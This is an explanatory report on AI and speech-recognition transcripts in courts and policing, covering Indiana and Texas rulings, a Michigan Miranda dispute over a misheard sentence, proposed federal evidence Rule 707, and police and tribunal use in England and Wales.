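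Recordings of debates can miss words spoken in the chamber. In spring 2024 the Canadian Speaker told a member to withdraw a remark and then had her removed. She complained that Hansard had left out her words "I withdraw" (debate summarised on openparliament.ca). The Speaker replied that her microphone was off by then and that he had heard nothing over the noise, although she was only a few metres away (ruling on openparliament.ca). Canada's editors use notes from staff in the chamber as well as the audio. Speech recognition has only the audio, so words spoken away from a live microphone reach the report only if one of those staff hears them.

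## Certified court transcripts in Indiana and Texas

American appeal courts rely on one named person to vouch for the transcript, and in Indiana that person is the court reporter. Under Rule 28 of the Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure, *Preparation Of Transcript By Court Reporter*, the reporter certifies that the transcript is correct and signs the last page. Rule 11, *Duties Of Court Reporter*, allows reporters to use outside transcribers or transcription services for all or part of the work. The rule doesn't mention software, but the reporter must certify the transcript no matter who or what produced it.

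Two court decisions in 2026 tested this kind of arrangement. In Indiana, appeal judges reviewed a drug case from a transcript full of errors and suspected that AI had helped produce it. In Texas, the state's Supreme Court decided whether the transcript of a deposition, sworn testimony taken by lawyers before trial, needs a certified reporter.

### Williams v. State

Williams received a 40-year prison sentence after selling drugs to a man who overdosed and died. The Indiana Court of Appeals decided his appeal on 23 July 2026. The judges called the transcript "far from the best" and listed its faults in a footnote, which the legal blog Simple Justice quotes at length in *Can AI Be Trusted To Do Anything Right?*

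They gave four examples of errors that changed the meaning of testimony, a question or an objection. In four other places, the transcript had the wrong names for witnesses or trial lawyers. It also attributed statements to people who almost certainly did not make them. It attributed the prosecution's closing argument and a motion that presumably came from the prosecution to the judge, and an objection that presumably came from Williams's side to the bailiff.

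The judges wrote "presumably" because they were inferring from the text who must have spoken. This is easy when a transcript attributes a prosecutor's closing argument to the trial judge, since a judge does not ask the jury to convict. It is much harder when two police officers testify about the same evening and one officer's answer appears under the other's name. The footnote could include only errors visible in the text, so it would not have included a missing "not" in an otherwise sensible answer.

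The judges concluded from the types of errors that generative AI "may have assisted" with the transcript. The passage names no product and reports no explanation from the court reporter. 404 Media's headline, *A Court Reporter Submitted AI-Generated Errors in Official Court Transcript, Judge Says*, overstates the judges' certainty. 404 Media names Judge Paul Felix as the decision's author, while the linguistics blog Language Log names Judge Jeffrey L. Marchal.

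Language Log's *"Generative AI" != speech-to-text, diarization etc* (2026) argues that the errors almost certainly came from a speech recognition draft that the reporter failed to correct. Faulty diarization, or speaker attribution, would explain the wrong speakers. This is more plausible than a chatbot writing the transcript, though the distinction between speech recognition and chatbots is blurred in systems built on large language models. A careless human could also have made the errors without software, as the reporter in the 1965 Carter and Slater case did by putting a man named Bob into the testimony.

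The reporter's duty is the same whatever caused the errors. The judges wrote that AI can be a productive tool, and that its users must "proofread and ensure the accuracy of the generated product". The cause still matters a good deal to anyone looking for further errors. Mistakes in a speech recognition draft tend to sound like the real words, but if a language model then tidied the draft, some passages might read perfectly and have little to do with what the witness said.

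The judges decided the appeal anyway. They quoted a 2001 Indiana decision saying that trial records "are rarely if ever perfect", and according to Simple Justice they did not think the errors bad enough to impede their review. Whether that is reasonable depends on the grounds of the appeal. A closing argument attributed to the wrong speaker does little harm if the dispute is over a police search, but it could do a lot if the appellant says that the prosecutor misled the jury in closing or that the judge took sides.

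### Correcting the record

Rule 32 of the Indiana Rules of Appellate Procedure, *Correction Or Modification Of Clerk's Record Or Transcript*, sets out how to correct a transcript. Any party who thinks the transcript is wrong can ask the trial court to resolve the disagreement. The trial court can do so until the appellant's reply brief, the last written argument, is due. After that, the party needs the appeal court's permission. The trial court's order either confirms the transcript or corrects it to reflect what happened, and a corrected transcript must be labelled as corrected.

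A party who does not challenge a transcript is bound by it. In *Bryan D. Cowan v. State of Indiana* (2009), the Indiana Court of Appeals noted that Cowan had complained about the record without following the Rule 32 procedure, and it presumed that the record needed no changes. An appellant therefore has to notice the error, raise it in time and persuade the trial court that something else was said. The correction then helps the appeal only if the corrected words matter to one of its arguments.

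According to Simple Justice, lawyers often miss transcript errors because many don't do the proofreading they are supposed to do, and many cannot remember exactly what a witness said months earlier. A defendant who changes lawyers for the appeal is worse off, since the new lawyer was not in the courtroom. In Williams's case, a new lawyer could have seen from the transcript that the closing argument was under the wrong name, but not that "could" should have been "couldn't". Evidently nobody had the errors corrected before the judges read the transcript.

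If a sound recording exists, listening to it would settle most of these questions, but Rule 32 doesn't require anyone to do so. A trial judge who relies on memory to decide what a witness said is not in a much better position than the lawyers.

### Automatic transcripts for commitment appeals

Indiana's courts were already using AI transcripts deliberately. Under state law, a judge can commit a person who is mentally ill and either dangerous or gravely disabled for up to 90 days. An ordinary appeal takes longer than that, so the patient has usually left hospital by the time the appeal judges are ready to rule, and they often dismiss the case as moot because a ruling would no longer make a difference. In July 2024 the Indiana Supreme Court approved a faster procedure for these appeals in Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, in its *Order Establishing the Marion County Expedited Mental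 Health Appeals Pilot Project* (2024).

*Involuntary Commitments, Artificial Intelligence & Expedited Appeals* (Pachmayr, 2025), written by the clerk of Indiana's appellate courts, describes the state's pilot. The group that designed it, which included judges and lawyers for both sides, agreed that transcripts were the main obstacle to faster appeals. Court reporters have 45 days to produce one, and many said this deadline was already hard to meet. In the pilot, speech recognition software from The Record Exchange, which already supplied the county's courts, transcribes the hearing. An Anthropic language model, given medical and legal reference material, then revises the text to make it more accurate, and the transcript is ready within minutes.

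| | Ordinary appeal | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript due after the notice of appeal | 45 days | 5 days |
| Briefing period | about 150 days | 25 days |
| Limit on the appellant's brief | 14,000 words | 4,200 words |
| Average time from notice to ruling | 143.3 days (2023, including dismissals) | 30.85 days (first seven cases) |

The average fell by about 112 days, only partly because of the software. Compared with a reporter who met the 45-day deadline, the automatic transcript would have saved about 40 days. The rest of the reduction came from shorter briefs and tighter deadlines.

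Those 40 days still matter a great deal to the patient. A patient in the pilot must file the notice of appeal within five days of the commitment order, so at the average pace the ruling comes about 36 days after the order and can affect up to 54 days of the commitment. If a reporter delivered the transcript on the 45th day and everything else stayed the same, about two weeks would be left, and there might be none if the reporter needed an extension.

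Accuracy is harder to judge because Pachmayr mentions "robust testing" before the launch but gives no error rate. In the second step, the language model apparently receives only the first program's text, not the audio. It can repair a sentence that makes no sense, but it can't check the result against what the witness said, so it may replace an obvious error with a plausible one. Software also transcribes some speakers less accurately. Whisper invented more text for people with aphasia, partly because of their long pauses, and some patients at a commitment hearing may speak just as haltingly.

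The pilot has a safeguard that would have helped the Williams judges. The file that goes to the appeal court must include a link to the recording, and the lawyers must cite both the page and the time in the recording for each passage they rely on, so a judge who doubts a line can listen to it. The safeguard works only for cited passages. If the software drops a sentence in which the patient agreed to take medication, the transcript has no line to cite, and the patient's lawyer will find the gap only by listening to the hearing. The lawyer has ten days to do that and write the brief.

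A party who can't get an adequate transcript may ask to leave the pilot and order one from the court reporter, but the patient then loses the speed that was the reason for joining. A patient whose speech the software handles badly may have to choose between a poor transcript and an appeal that comes too late.

The pilot's terms don't require anyone to certify the automatic text, although the notice of appeal form still asks the court reporter to transcribe, certify and file the hearing. The terms also limit what can go wrong by admitting only patients represented by the county's public defenders and saying that the appeal should argue only that the evidence was too weak to justify commitment. At first the parties could not ask the judges to reconsider a ruling. The *Order Modifying the Marion County Expedited Mental Health Appeals Pilot Project* (2025) gave them two days to do so, which is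 also their last chance to point out a transcription error behind the ruling.

### A deposition made with Skribe

Texas judges faced a different question, because the disputed transcript came from a deposition. Lawyers take depositions out of court, often by video call, and use the transcripts to prepare for trial, support written arguments or challenge witnesses who change their account.

The Supreme Court of Texas' *In re Patrick Hughey* (2026) describes a deposition recorded through Skribe.ai instead of by a stenographer. Hughey had sued his former employer, Reddico Construction, for wrongful termination, and his lawyer gave notice that a company representative, Ms Redd, would testify this way. A notary swore Redd in, and Hughey's lawyer recorded the session on Zoom. Skribe's software transcribed the video, with help from a human transcriptionist who was not a certified reporter. Redd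 then reviewed the transcript, made some corrections and certified that it was accurate.

When Hughey's lawyer scheduled three more depositions in the same way, Reddico asked the trial court to stop them and to forbid the use of the first transcript. Reddico relied on a section of the Texas Government Code under which, with some exceptions, all depositions "must be reported by a certified shorthand reporter". It did not question the accuracy of the transcript, which its own representative had checked. Hughey relied on the rules of civil procedure, which let parties use a written transcription of a non-stenographic recording as they would a stenographer's transcript.

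The trial court sided with Reddico on 1 April 2025. Its order cancelled the depositions set for late March and barred use of the Skribe transcript. Hughey asked for a writ of mandamus, an order from a higher court that corrects a judge's clear legal error before the case ends. Higher courts grant one only if an ordinary appeal would come too late to help.

The Texas Court of Appeals, in *In Re Patrick Hughey v. the State of Texas* (2025), refused two months later without ruling on whether the Government Code required a certified reporter. The judges reasoned that Hughey could still play the video to the jury, and that he had two months between the trial court's ruling and the trial to have a certified reporter transcribe it. In their view, the order made him spend money and effort but did not deprive him of an important right.

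In June 2026, the Supreme Court of Texas agreed to hear the case (Martínez, 2026, *Texas Justices To Hear AI-Aided Deposition Transcript Fight*). At the October hearing, the justices seemed reluctant to ban AI-aided deposition transcripts outright and pointed to other safeguards, according to Law360's *Texas Justices Seem Hesitant To Ban AI Deposition Transcripts*.

### What the Texas Supreme Court decided

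The court ruled for Hughey on 4 December 2026. It first disagreed with the appeal court about the remedy, reasoning that if Hughey had obeyed the order and paid a certified reporter, the dispute would have ended and he would have had nothing to appeal. The justices questioned why either side had fought so hard over a few transcripts, but took the case because the issue kept coming up and was unlikely to reach them any other way.

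On the main question, the justices held that Texas law neither requires nor forbids any particular way of transcribing a non-stenographic deposition, so lawyers may use "any reliable means of their choosing". The trial court therefore made a legal error by striking the transcript only because no certified reporter had prepared it. The justices noted that the Government Code's wording seems at first to go further than even Reddico wanted, since Reddico accepted that parties could record depositions on video without a stenographer. In their view, Reddico had misunderstood how the code and the rules of procedure fit together.

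In *Burr v. Shannon* (1980), a tenant suing her landlord wanted to tape-record his deposition. The trial judge ruled that she could use it at trial only if a certified reporter recorded it, but the Supreme Court of Texas sided with the tenant. As the state's attorney general, Abbott later advised in *GA-0928* that a party, the party's lawyer or a full-time employee of either could record a deposition without a stenographer. The 2026 ruling extends this freedom to the written version of the recording.

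ABA Journal's *Texas Supreme Court clears way for AI deposition transcripts* (2026) fairly describes the decision as opening the door to more use of AI by lawyers, but the court did not find AI transcripts accurate. It expressly declined to decide whether Skribe's method was reliable, or even whether it should be called "AI". The decision concerns depositions, so it does not support automatic transcripts of trials.

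An opposing party who thinks a transcript is wrong can object, and the trial judge can order a certified reporter to transcribe the recording again if there is good cause. The use of software is not good cause by itself. The objector has to show that either the method or the particular transcript is unreliable. If a product does well on average but badly with one witness's accent, the objector can challenge that witness's transcript without proving that the product is unreliable in general.

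Showing that a deposition transcript is inaccurate can take a long time. At the rates Harrington and colleagues cite, transcribing a three-hour deposition from scratch would take 12 to 30 hours. An opponent who suspects only a few passages can replay just those, but this will miss errors in passages nobody suspects. Non-stenographic depositions are by definition recorded, so there is always a recording to check. An opponent can also arrange a second record in advance. Under Rule 199.1, in a copy published by South Texas College of Law, the party taking the deposition must announce the method at least five days ahead, and any other party may add a second method, such as a stenographer, normally at its own expense.

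The court's other safeguard is that a lawyer who intentionally or recklessly uses a materially wrong transcript risks severe sanctions from the trial court and the state bar. This covers a lawyer who knows that a "not" is missing and stays quiet, or who ignores obvious signs that the text is unreliable. It doesn't clearly cover a lawyer who mistakenly trusted a transcript that read smoothly, which is probably more common. The lawyer who orders the transcript also has a client who may benefit from an error, whereas an independent reporter represents neither side.

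### Reporters, delay and missing records

Court reporters have made that argument for years. Texas reporters accused the state commission that certifies them of ignoring companies that sell AI deposition services (Torralva, 2024, *Court Reporters Say Texas Judicial Branch Certification Commission 'Turns a Blind Eye'*). One of them, Jo Holmgren, took the commission to court. Reporters' associations, deposition companies and trial lawyers' groups filed briefs or letters in Hughey's case.

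Court reporters' argument about accuracy draws on cases such as the 2023 trial of Alex Murdaugh, a South Carolina lawyer convicted of two murders. ABA Journal's *Court reporters are fighting back against generative AI* reports that the defence ordered a draft transcript of a previous day's hearing, made from a digital recording, but found it of little use, and the trial continued without it. The article adds that appeal courts have overturned convictions in other cases because of faulty digital recording. These examples are stronger evidence against digital recording than against transcription software. If a microphone fails, neither software nor a human transcriber can recover the words from the recording, but a reporter in the room may have heard them.

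A certificate also does not prove that a transcript is accurate. Jones and Kalbfeld tested certified court reporters in Philadelphia, who got about one word in six wrong on sentences in African American English. Accountability is a stronger argument for court reporters, because a lawyer who finds an error knows whom to ask about it, and a reporter who certifies a transcript carelessly risks their livelihood.

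The opposing case is about time and money. Hughey complained that the trial court had taken away his right to litigate in a "cost-conscious manner". Under Indiana's Rule 11, if the reporter misses the transcript deadline, the appellant must ask the appeal court within seven days to compel delivery or risk having the appeal dismissed.

When no transcript is available, Indiana's Rule 31 works much like the federal rule. A party writes a sworn account of the evidence, the other side has fifteen days to respond, and the trial court certifies the result. If the judge's own conduct is in dispute and the judge refuses to certify the account, the judge must file a sworn recollection of that conduct.

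Courts in other states expect appellants to try something similar before they ask for a new trial. In the 2026 New York case *People v Meyers*, the judges repeated that losing a reporter's notes is rarely enough to overturn a conviction. The defendant has to show that trying to reconstruct the record would be futile. In an earlier case, where nobody could find a transcript of the trial or the sentencing, New York judges overturned the conviction because the record could not be reconstructed. SADO's *Ask an appellate attorney*, written by public defenders in Michigan, warns that a missing transcript seldom helps a defendant, because it makes errors at trial harder to prove.

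A bad transcript can be worse for the appellant than a missing one. When the transcript is missing, everybody knows the record needs rebuilding, and both sides can contribute what they remember. But the court presumes that an existing transcript is right, so the appellant has to prove it wrong before anyone will look for better evidence. Replacing a missing transcript with an unchecked automatic one can therefore put that burden on the appellant. The automatic transcript helps an appellant who would otherwise have run out of time only if it has few errors or somebody later checks it against the recording.

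On 24 August 2026, a month after the Williams decision, the Indiana Supreme Court called the pilot very successful at speeding up appeals and extended it until 28 February 2027 (*Order Extending the Marion County Expedited Mental Health Appeals Pilot Project*, 2026). In the meantime, the court is considering whether to add the pilot's terms to the state's appellate rules. Those terms include the timestamps and the link to the recording, which would be just as useful in a criminal appeal with a certified transcript.

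## AI transcripts and police reports used as evidence

Appeal judges rely on a certified transcript of a hearing they did not attend. But a police interview usually comes to court with a recording, and the recording is the evidence. A transcript of the interview, whether made by a person or a program, only helps people follow the recording. Courts can therefore easily correct a speech recognition error, as long as somebody plays the relevant part.

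### U.S. v. Smith

Two detectives from Taylor, Michigan, interviewed a suspect named Smith on 1 August 2025, the day after his arrest. He later faced federal charges of sexually exploiting children and possessing child pornography. According to eDiscovery Today's *AI-Generated Transcript Mistake Doesn’t Impact Court Ruling* (2026), the detectives gave him a printed list of his rights after a bathroom break and had him initial each right, and one detective began reading the list aloud. Prosecutors later gave the defence and the court an AI transcript of the interview, in which Smith tells the detectives, "But I need to have an attorney here."

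Smith asked the court to exclude his statements. Judge Terrence Berg listened to the recording and heard Smith ask, "Do I need to have an attorney here?" He noted that no court reporter had checked the transcript and that prosecutors had provided it only to make the audio easier to follow. On 15 June 2026 he ruled that Smith had never clearly asked for a lawyer and had knowingly given up his rights.

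The ruling depends on three Supreme Court decisions. Under Miranda v. Arizona (1966), police must tell suspects in custody, before questioning them, that they have the right to silence and the right to a lawyer. Suspects may waive both. Under Edwards v. Arizona (1981), once a suspect asks for a lawyer, police must stop questioning until the lawyer is present or the suspect restarts the conversation. Davis v. United States (1994) limited that rule to requests clear enough that a reasonable officer in the circumstances would understand them as asking for a lawyer. Davis had said "Maybe I should talk to a lawyer", and the court held that the investigators could continue questioning him.

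Like Davis's "maybe", Smith's question was not a clear request for a lawyer, because he was asking the detectives for advice. The sentence in the transcript would probably have counted as a clear request. The software replaced one of the sentence's eight words, a word error rate of 12.5%. The result reads naturally, so a reviewer who had only the text would have had no reason to doubt it.

The Davis test depends on what an officer in the room would have understood, which a transcript made afterwards can't change. The transcript is only evidence of what Smith said, and it is weaker evidence than the recording.

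In *AI Error Nearly Gave Defendant His Constitutional Right To Counsel*, the legal commentator Patrice (2026) blames the law more than the software. He argues that courts have spent decades making the right to a lawyer harder to claim and find ambiguity in almost anything a suspect says. A suspect who asks detectives whether he needs a lawyer may well want one. Under a more generous test, either version of the sentence might have stopped the interview, and the software's mistake would not have mattered.

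### If nobody had played the recording

A judge who relied on the transcript would probably have found that Smith asked for a lawyer and that the detectives ignored him. His initials on the form would not have counted as a waiver, because under Edwards a suspect who has asked for a lawyer does not waive the right merely by answering more questions after another warning. Prosecutors could not then have used his answers to prove their case, but could have used them to challenge him if he testified differently at trial.

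They would probably have kept most of their other evidence, including material from an iPhone and WhatsApp. In a trade secrets case in California, 18 police officers and FBI agents arrived at Linwei Ding's home with a search warrant at about six on a Saturday morning. In its *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded Ding's statements because the agents had violated Miranda, but allowed the evidence from his devices because he had given the officers his passwords voluntarily.

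The error in Smith's case hurt the prosecution, which had supplied the transcript. Prosecutors had the recording and a strong reason to play it. If the software had instead turned a clear request for a lawyer into a question, only the defence would have had a reason to check. Smith's lawyer was not at the interview, and a client may remember asking for a lawyer without remembering the exact words.

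It would have been even worse if the software had skipped the sentence, because the transcript would not mention a lawyer, and a defence lawyer who played only the passages that looked important would miss the omission.

### Originals, authenticity and disputes over wording

Federal Rule of Evidence 1002 requires a party who wants to prove the contents of a recording to produce the recording, although a copy is usually enough. An AI transcript therefore cannot normally replace the recording. Rule 1004 makes an exception when the originals no longer exist, unless the party offering the substitute lost or destroyed them in bad faith. Some AI tools for social workers delete the audio once the text is ready, so a transcript or summary may be the best evidence left.

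The originals rule does not stop a detective who was in the room for a police interview from testifying from memory about what the suspect said, even if a recording exists, because the detective is describing the conversation and not the recording. Witnesses often reread documents before they testify. If a detective prepares by reading an AI transcript, a wrong word in it can reach the jury as the detective's own recollection.

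Authenticity is a separate requirement with a low threshold. Under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party says it is. A detective's testimony is usually enough to authenticate an interview recording. To authenticate a system's output, a party can offer evidence that the system produces an accurate result, and Rule 902(13) allows a written certificate instead of a live witness. The other side can still argue that the information is unreliable, according to a report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules. A certificate could show that a particular program made a transcript from Smith's interview, but not whether he said "Do" or "But".

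When lawyers play a recording in court, the jury often reads a transcript along with it. Judges usually tell jurors to follow what they hear if the two differ. In an unrelated Florida case from 2008, also called *United States v. Smith*, a federal judge held that the court reporter need not transcribe a tape played in court, just as the reporter need not copy out a document shown to the jury. The judge reasoned that transcribing it would cause pointless disputes over accuracy and cost money without improving justice on appeal, where judges can listen to the tape.

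A party who thinks a transcript is wrong normally objects before trial and proposes other wording. The two sides often agree on a text. If they cannot, the judge can compare the transcript with the recording, or the jury can receive both versions. Either method should work with a clear recording like Smith's, but if the recording is indistinct, the version jurors read first may influence what they hear.

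All of this assumes the recording is genuine. The committee has a working draft of a rule for recordings that one party says were fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would first have to present real evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the recording was more likely genuine than not. The committee sees no need to adopt the rule yet. In a survey of federal judges, only fifteen reported dealing with a possible deepfake.

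### Proposed Rule 707

No federal rule specifically addresses AI transcripts. The closest proposal is Rule 707, which would cover AI evidence that a party offers without an expert witness. An expert who relies on AI must already show under Rule 702 that the method is reliable. A party could avoid that requirement by presenting the output directly or through someone who, in the committee's phrase, merely "pressed the button".

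Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, whose example of the same gap is that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. The gap is narrower for transcripts because the originals rule usually requires the recording itself.

The committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice voting against, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Comments closed in February 2026. Some commentators thought a rule was premature, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that AI evidence was already appearing without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most thought the phrase "machine-generated" in the original proposal was too broad.

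On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward. It rewrote the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" instead and planned to ask technology experts about it in the autumn. Under the new draft:

- the party offering the evidence would have to give the other side reasonable notice;
- the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output;
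- in exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, by LCJ, a group that speaks for companies and defence lawyers in civil cases, describes a symposium scheduled for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all. The latest report, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

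Even if the rule survives, it might not apply to a case like Smith's, because it covers only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An AI transcript of a clear interview would probably fall outside the rule, since typing up clear speech takes no expertise. The rule could affect transcripts of indistinct recordings, where working out the words usually does take expertise.

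The committee's draft note lists points for a judge to consider, and several match known weaknesses of speech recognition. One is whether the system's training data represents the population involved in the case. A defendant who speaks African American English could use that point to ask for error rates on speakers like him. Another is whether the system has been validated in similar conditions. A test on audiobooks would not validate it for a recording made in a moving car. A third is whether the output can be reproduced, and the sentences Whisper invents often can't be.

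### Poor recordings

Covert recordings, emergency calls and street footage often have much worse sound than interviews, and they are the recordings investigators would most like help with. Harrington told a House of Lords committee that AI would not solve the problems of transcribing them. She thought it might be useful for better recordings, such as police interviews with suspects, as part of a carefully managed procedure that accounts for the risks.

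Evidence on how transcription software behaves supports that distinction. The software often produces words for speech that trained listeners cannot make out, so an investigator with a bad recording and a fluent AI transcript cannot easily tell which words came from the sound. Reading the transcript may also prime the investigator to hear its words in the recording. An AI draft of a bad recording can therefore be worse than no transcript.

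Berg resolved the dispute by playing the recording, in which the words were clear. A judge could not do the same with an unclear recording, because each listener may hear something different. The court would need an expert who has transcribed the passage without seeing the software's version.

### Interview transcripts in England and Wales

English criminal courts use the same materials but rely more on the text. *For the Record*, a 2023 pilot study by linguists working with one police force, describes how police record interviews with suspects and have staff transcribe them. People in the case then tend to use the transcript rather than the audio. The linguists found room for improvement and proposed training transcribers in consistency, accuracy and neutrality.

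Police witnesses explained in evidence published by the UK Parliament that the transcript goes from the police to the prosecutors, then to the defence, and finally to the court as an agreed document. At that session, Lord Blencathra asked them why courts have interview transcripts read aloud even when the recording is very clear. Linguists, including Helen Fraser of the priming experiments, discussed the practice at another session, also published by the UK Parliament. When somebody else reads a suspect's answer aloud, the jury hears the reader's tone and timing. Someone reading from the AI transcript of Smith's interview would have delivered his question as a demand.

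Because the transcript is an agreed document, the defence is responsible for objecting to it before trial. This protects a defendant whose lawyer has listened to the interview, but does little for one whose lawyer has only read the text. An English judge who receives an agreed transcript also has less reason to listen to the recording than a judge in a contested American case like Smith's, who may listen even if neither side has settled the wording.

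Interviews with vulnerable witnesses are handled slightly differently. Evidence published by the UK Parliament includes a worked example of a murder trial, in which police video the witness's interview and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which brings most prosecutions, ordinarily sends the video to an outside company for transcription. Lawyers then use the transcript to prepare the case. Either the police or the company could use transcription software.

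Police do not transcribe every interview in full. Under Surrey Police's *Audio/Visually Recorded Interviews*, staff need a team leader's authorisation to prepare a word-for-word transcript. Before charge, typists write records of suspects' interviews only in rape and serious sexual offence cases that a detective inspector thinks have a realistic chance of meeting the standard for prosecution. Cheap speech recognition could give investigators and defence lawyers imperfect transcripts of interviews for which they would otherwise often have only a short summary or nothing.

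The main attraction of automatic transcription is the time it saves. Katz (2026), a government minister, told a member of the House of Lords in a letter that several forces were using it to turn interviews and footage into text for case files, and that one tool had saved an estimated 33,000 investigator hours. If typing up an hour of sound takes four to ten hours, that would correspond to 3,300 to 8,250 hours of recordings, or somewhat more if officers spent time checking the drafts. The estimate measures labour, so a tool that put errors into case files could save just as many hours. Forces have adopted the technology at different speeds. In 2025 Devon and Cornwall Police were not using it for interviews, but were looking at whether it could make the work more efficient.

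A transcript, whether made by a person or by software, can be checked only if the recording survives. The UK government's *PACE Codes E and F* (2018), the statutory codes on recording interviews, include a part on keeping recordings secure on digital networks. For other footage, such as video from officers' cameras or from witnesses, the government's *Digital Imaging and Multimedia Procedure v3.0* gives national guidance on how police capture and store images and accompanying sound. When questions are translated, an interview recording preserves what the suspect heard only if it also captured the translation.

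### Reports and statements written by software

A police report is an officer's account in the officer's own words, whereas a transcript is meant to reproduce what somebody said. Axon, which makes police body cameras, now sells a program called Draft One that drafts a police report from the camera's audio for the officer to edit and sign.

American courts treat such reports differently from recordings. Federal hearsay rules generally stop prosecutors from using an officer's report to prove to a criminal jury what the officer observed, so the officer has to testify. But prosecutors read reports when deciding whether to bring charges, judges often read them when police ask for a warrant, and defence lawyers use them to advise clients on whether to plead guilty. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so in many cases nobody questions the officer about the report under oath.

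A report drafted from audio can hide an error that would be visible in a transcript. If the software misheard a suspect as it misheard Smith, a transcript would contain the words "But I need to have an attorney here", and a lawyer could check them against that point in the recording. A report might state only that the suspect asked for a lawyer, with no quotation to check and perhaps no timestamp. An officer skimming it might accept the statement, remembering that the suspect had mentioned a lawyer.

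Officers have an advantage over other reviewers because they were at the scene. They can remove a remark that came from a television or a bystander, and add what the microphone missed, such as a gesture or a smell. But their memory fades, and an officer who reads the draft at the end of a long shift may accept a sentence that is plausible but wrong. If the police department keeps the first draft, the defence can see which sentences the software wrote and what the officer changed. Otherwise, it can compare the signed report only with the camera footage.

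Dolan and Hill (2026), in *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal*, describe an English appeal involving a police officer's deliberate misuse of AI. The appellant, Jerome Gibson, had pleaded guilty to causing grievous bodily harm, threatening someone with a blade and damaging property, and received 44 months in prison. The officer had put the transcript of the victim's interview into Microsoft Copilot and asked it to write a victim personal statement, which tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. He asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible", focused on the knife, and for the most tear-jerking version Copilot could write. He also told it to aim for the higher harm category in the sentencing guideline.

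The sentencing judge saw that the statement read more like advocacy and used only two facts from it, that Gibson had worn a balaclava and that the victim feared he meant to kill her. The appeal judges were satisfied that she had said both things in her interview. They held on 22 September 2026 that the statement had not lengthened the sentence, so this part of the appeal failed. They called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and ruled that nobody in a criminal case should rely on a statement prepared this way. The officer is under investigation over this and other cases.

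Copilot apparently distorted the victim's account by following the officer's instructions, without inventing an event. Both disputed facts were true, so comparing them with the interview would not have exposed the problem. Dolan and Hill note that police officers may properly write a statement for a witness, provided that it reflects the witness's own uninfluenced account and that the witness reads or hears it, adopts it as true and signs it. They propose changing the declaration of truth that witnesses sign, so that it either confirms that AI did not produce the statement or discloses that AI helped.

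By late October 2026, police forces in England and Wales had been told to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements (Thorne, 2026, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI in court cases*). The instruction came from Alex Murray, head of the new national centre Police.AI, according to *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, a blog post by the compliance training company VinciWorks. Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, warns that reading an AI output is not the same as checking it against the evidence.

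The plan to use AI in prosecutions continues despite the pause. According to the version of Thorne's article in Police Professional, Police.AI is developing its own tools to prepare case files and check their quality, with pilots starting in 2026 and a national rollout planned for 2027. If one AI tool prepares a file and another checks it, both may work from the same transcript. A misheard word would then look consistent throughout the file, and only someone who listened to the interview recording would find it.

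## Court-run transcription in England and Wales, Kerala and the Philippines

Some court systems now supply speech recognition to their own judges and staff, so individual reporters and lawyers no longer decide alone whether to use it. England and Wales, the Indian state of Kerala and the Philippines have all tried this since 2023. Of the three, only the Philippine judiciary is known to have given accuracy figures, and it has not explained how it measured them.

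### England and Wales

HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) finished testing AI transcription at the start of 2025 in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, which hears appeals against refusals of asylum and other immigration decisions. A year later the courts minister, Sackman (2026), in *Criminal Proceedings*, told a member of Parliament that the work had "evidenced strong accuracy", but gave no error rate. Even if overall accuracy was good, it could be poor for the appellants, many of whom speak English as a second language or testify through an interpreter.

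In May 2025 Sackman said that the ministry was aiming for AI transcripts about as accurate as the 99.5% its contracts require of human transcribers. If that means a word error rate of 0.5%, an hour of testimony at 9,000 words could contain up to 45 errors, compared with 450 to 1,080 at the leading systems' usual error rates for spontaneous speech.

Human reviewers would therefore have to remove at least nine in ten errors. The hospital transcriptionists in Zhou and colleagues' study did this when correcting dictation, but Kuhn and colleagues' volunteers removed fewer than half.

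In January 2026 a member asked whether AI transcripts would have the same evidential status as human ones in appeals and in judicial review, where a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Sackman replied that any wider use would require HMCTS to define that status and to have people review the transcripts. She also promised procedures for finding, challenging and correcting errors.

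The Ministry of Justice has since expanded the tribunal tool, Judicial Transcribe, to judges throughout the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, according to its *AI Action Plan Explorer*. The tool turns evidence, arguments and spoken decisions into structured case notes and hearing records. The ministry was still preparing the tool's entry under the government's transparency standard for algorithms. Its description of the earlier pilots, *Justice Transcribe in Courts*, lists faster preparation of decisions and less manual note-taking but gives no accuracy figure. Neither account describes the evidential status or the correction procedure that Sackman had said would be necessary.

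A tribunal judge who uses these notes was at the hearing and may notice a mistake, but may write the decision some time later and have taken few notes of their own because the software was taking them. Asylum appeals often depend on whether the appellant's account is consistent, so a wrong date in the notes could make a truthful person look unreliable. The appellant receives the decision but may never see the notes the judge used.

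The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, is a harder case because people who were not in court rely on its transcripts. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced, in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a study of whether its in-house tool, Justice Transcribe, could meet the required accuracy while cutting time and cost. Victims have had to pay hundreds or thousands of pounds for a transcript. Sir Brian Leveson had recommended AI transcripts in his review of the criminal courts, according to New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026). The contracts with commercial transcribers are due for renewal in 2027, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain to test AI for court transcripts* (2026), so the study could influence what the ministry buys next.

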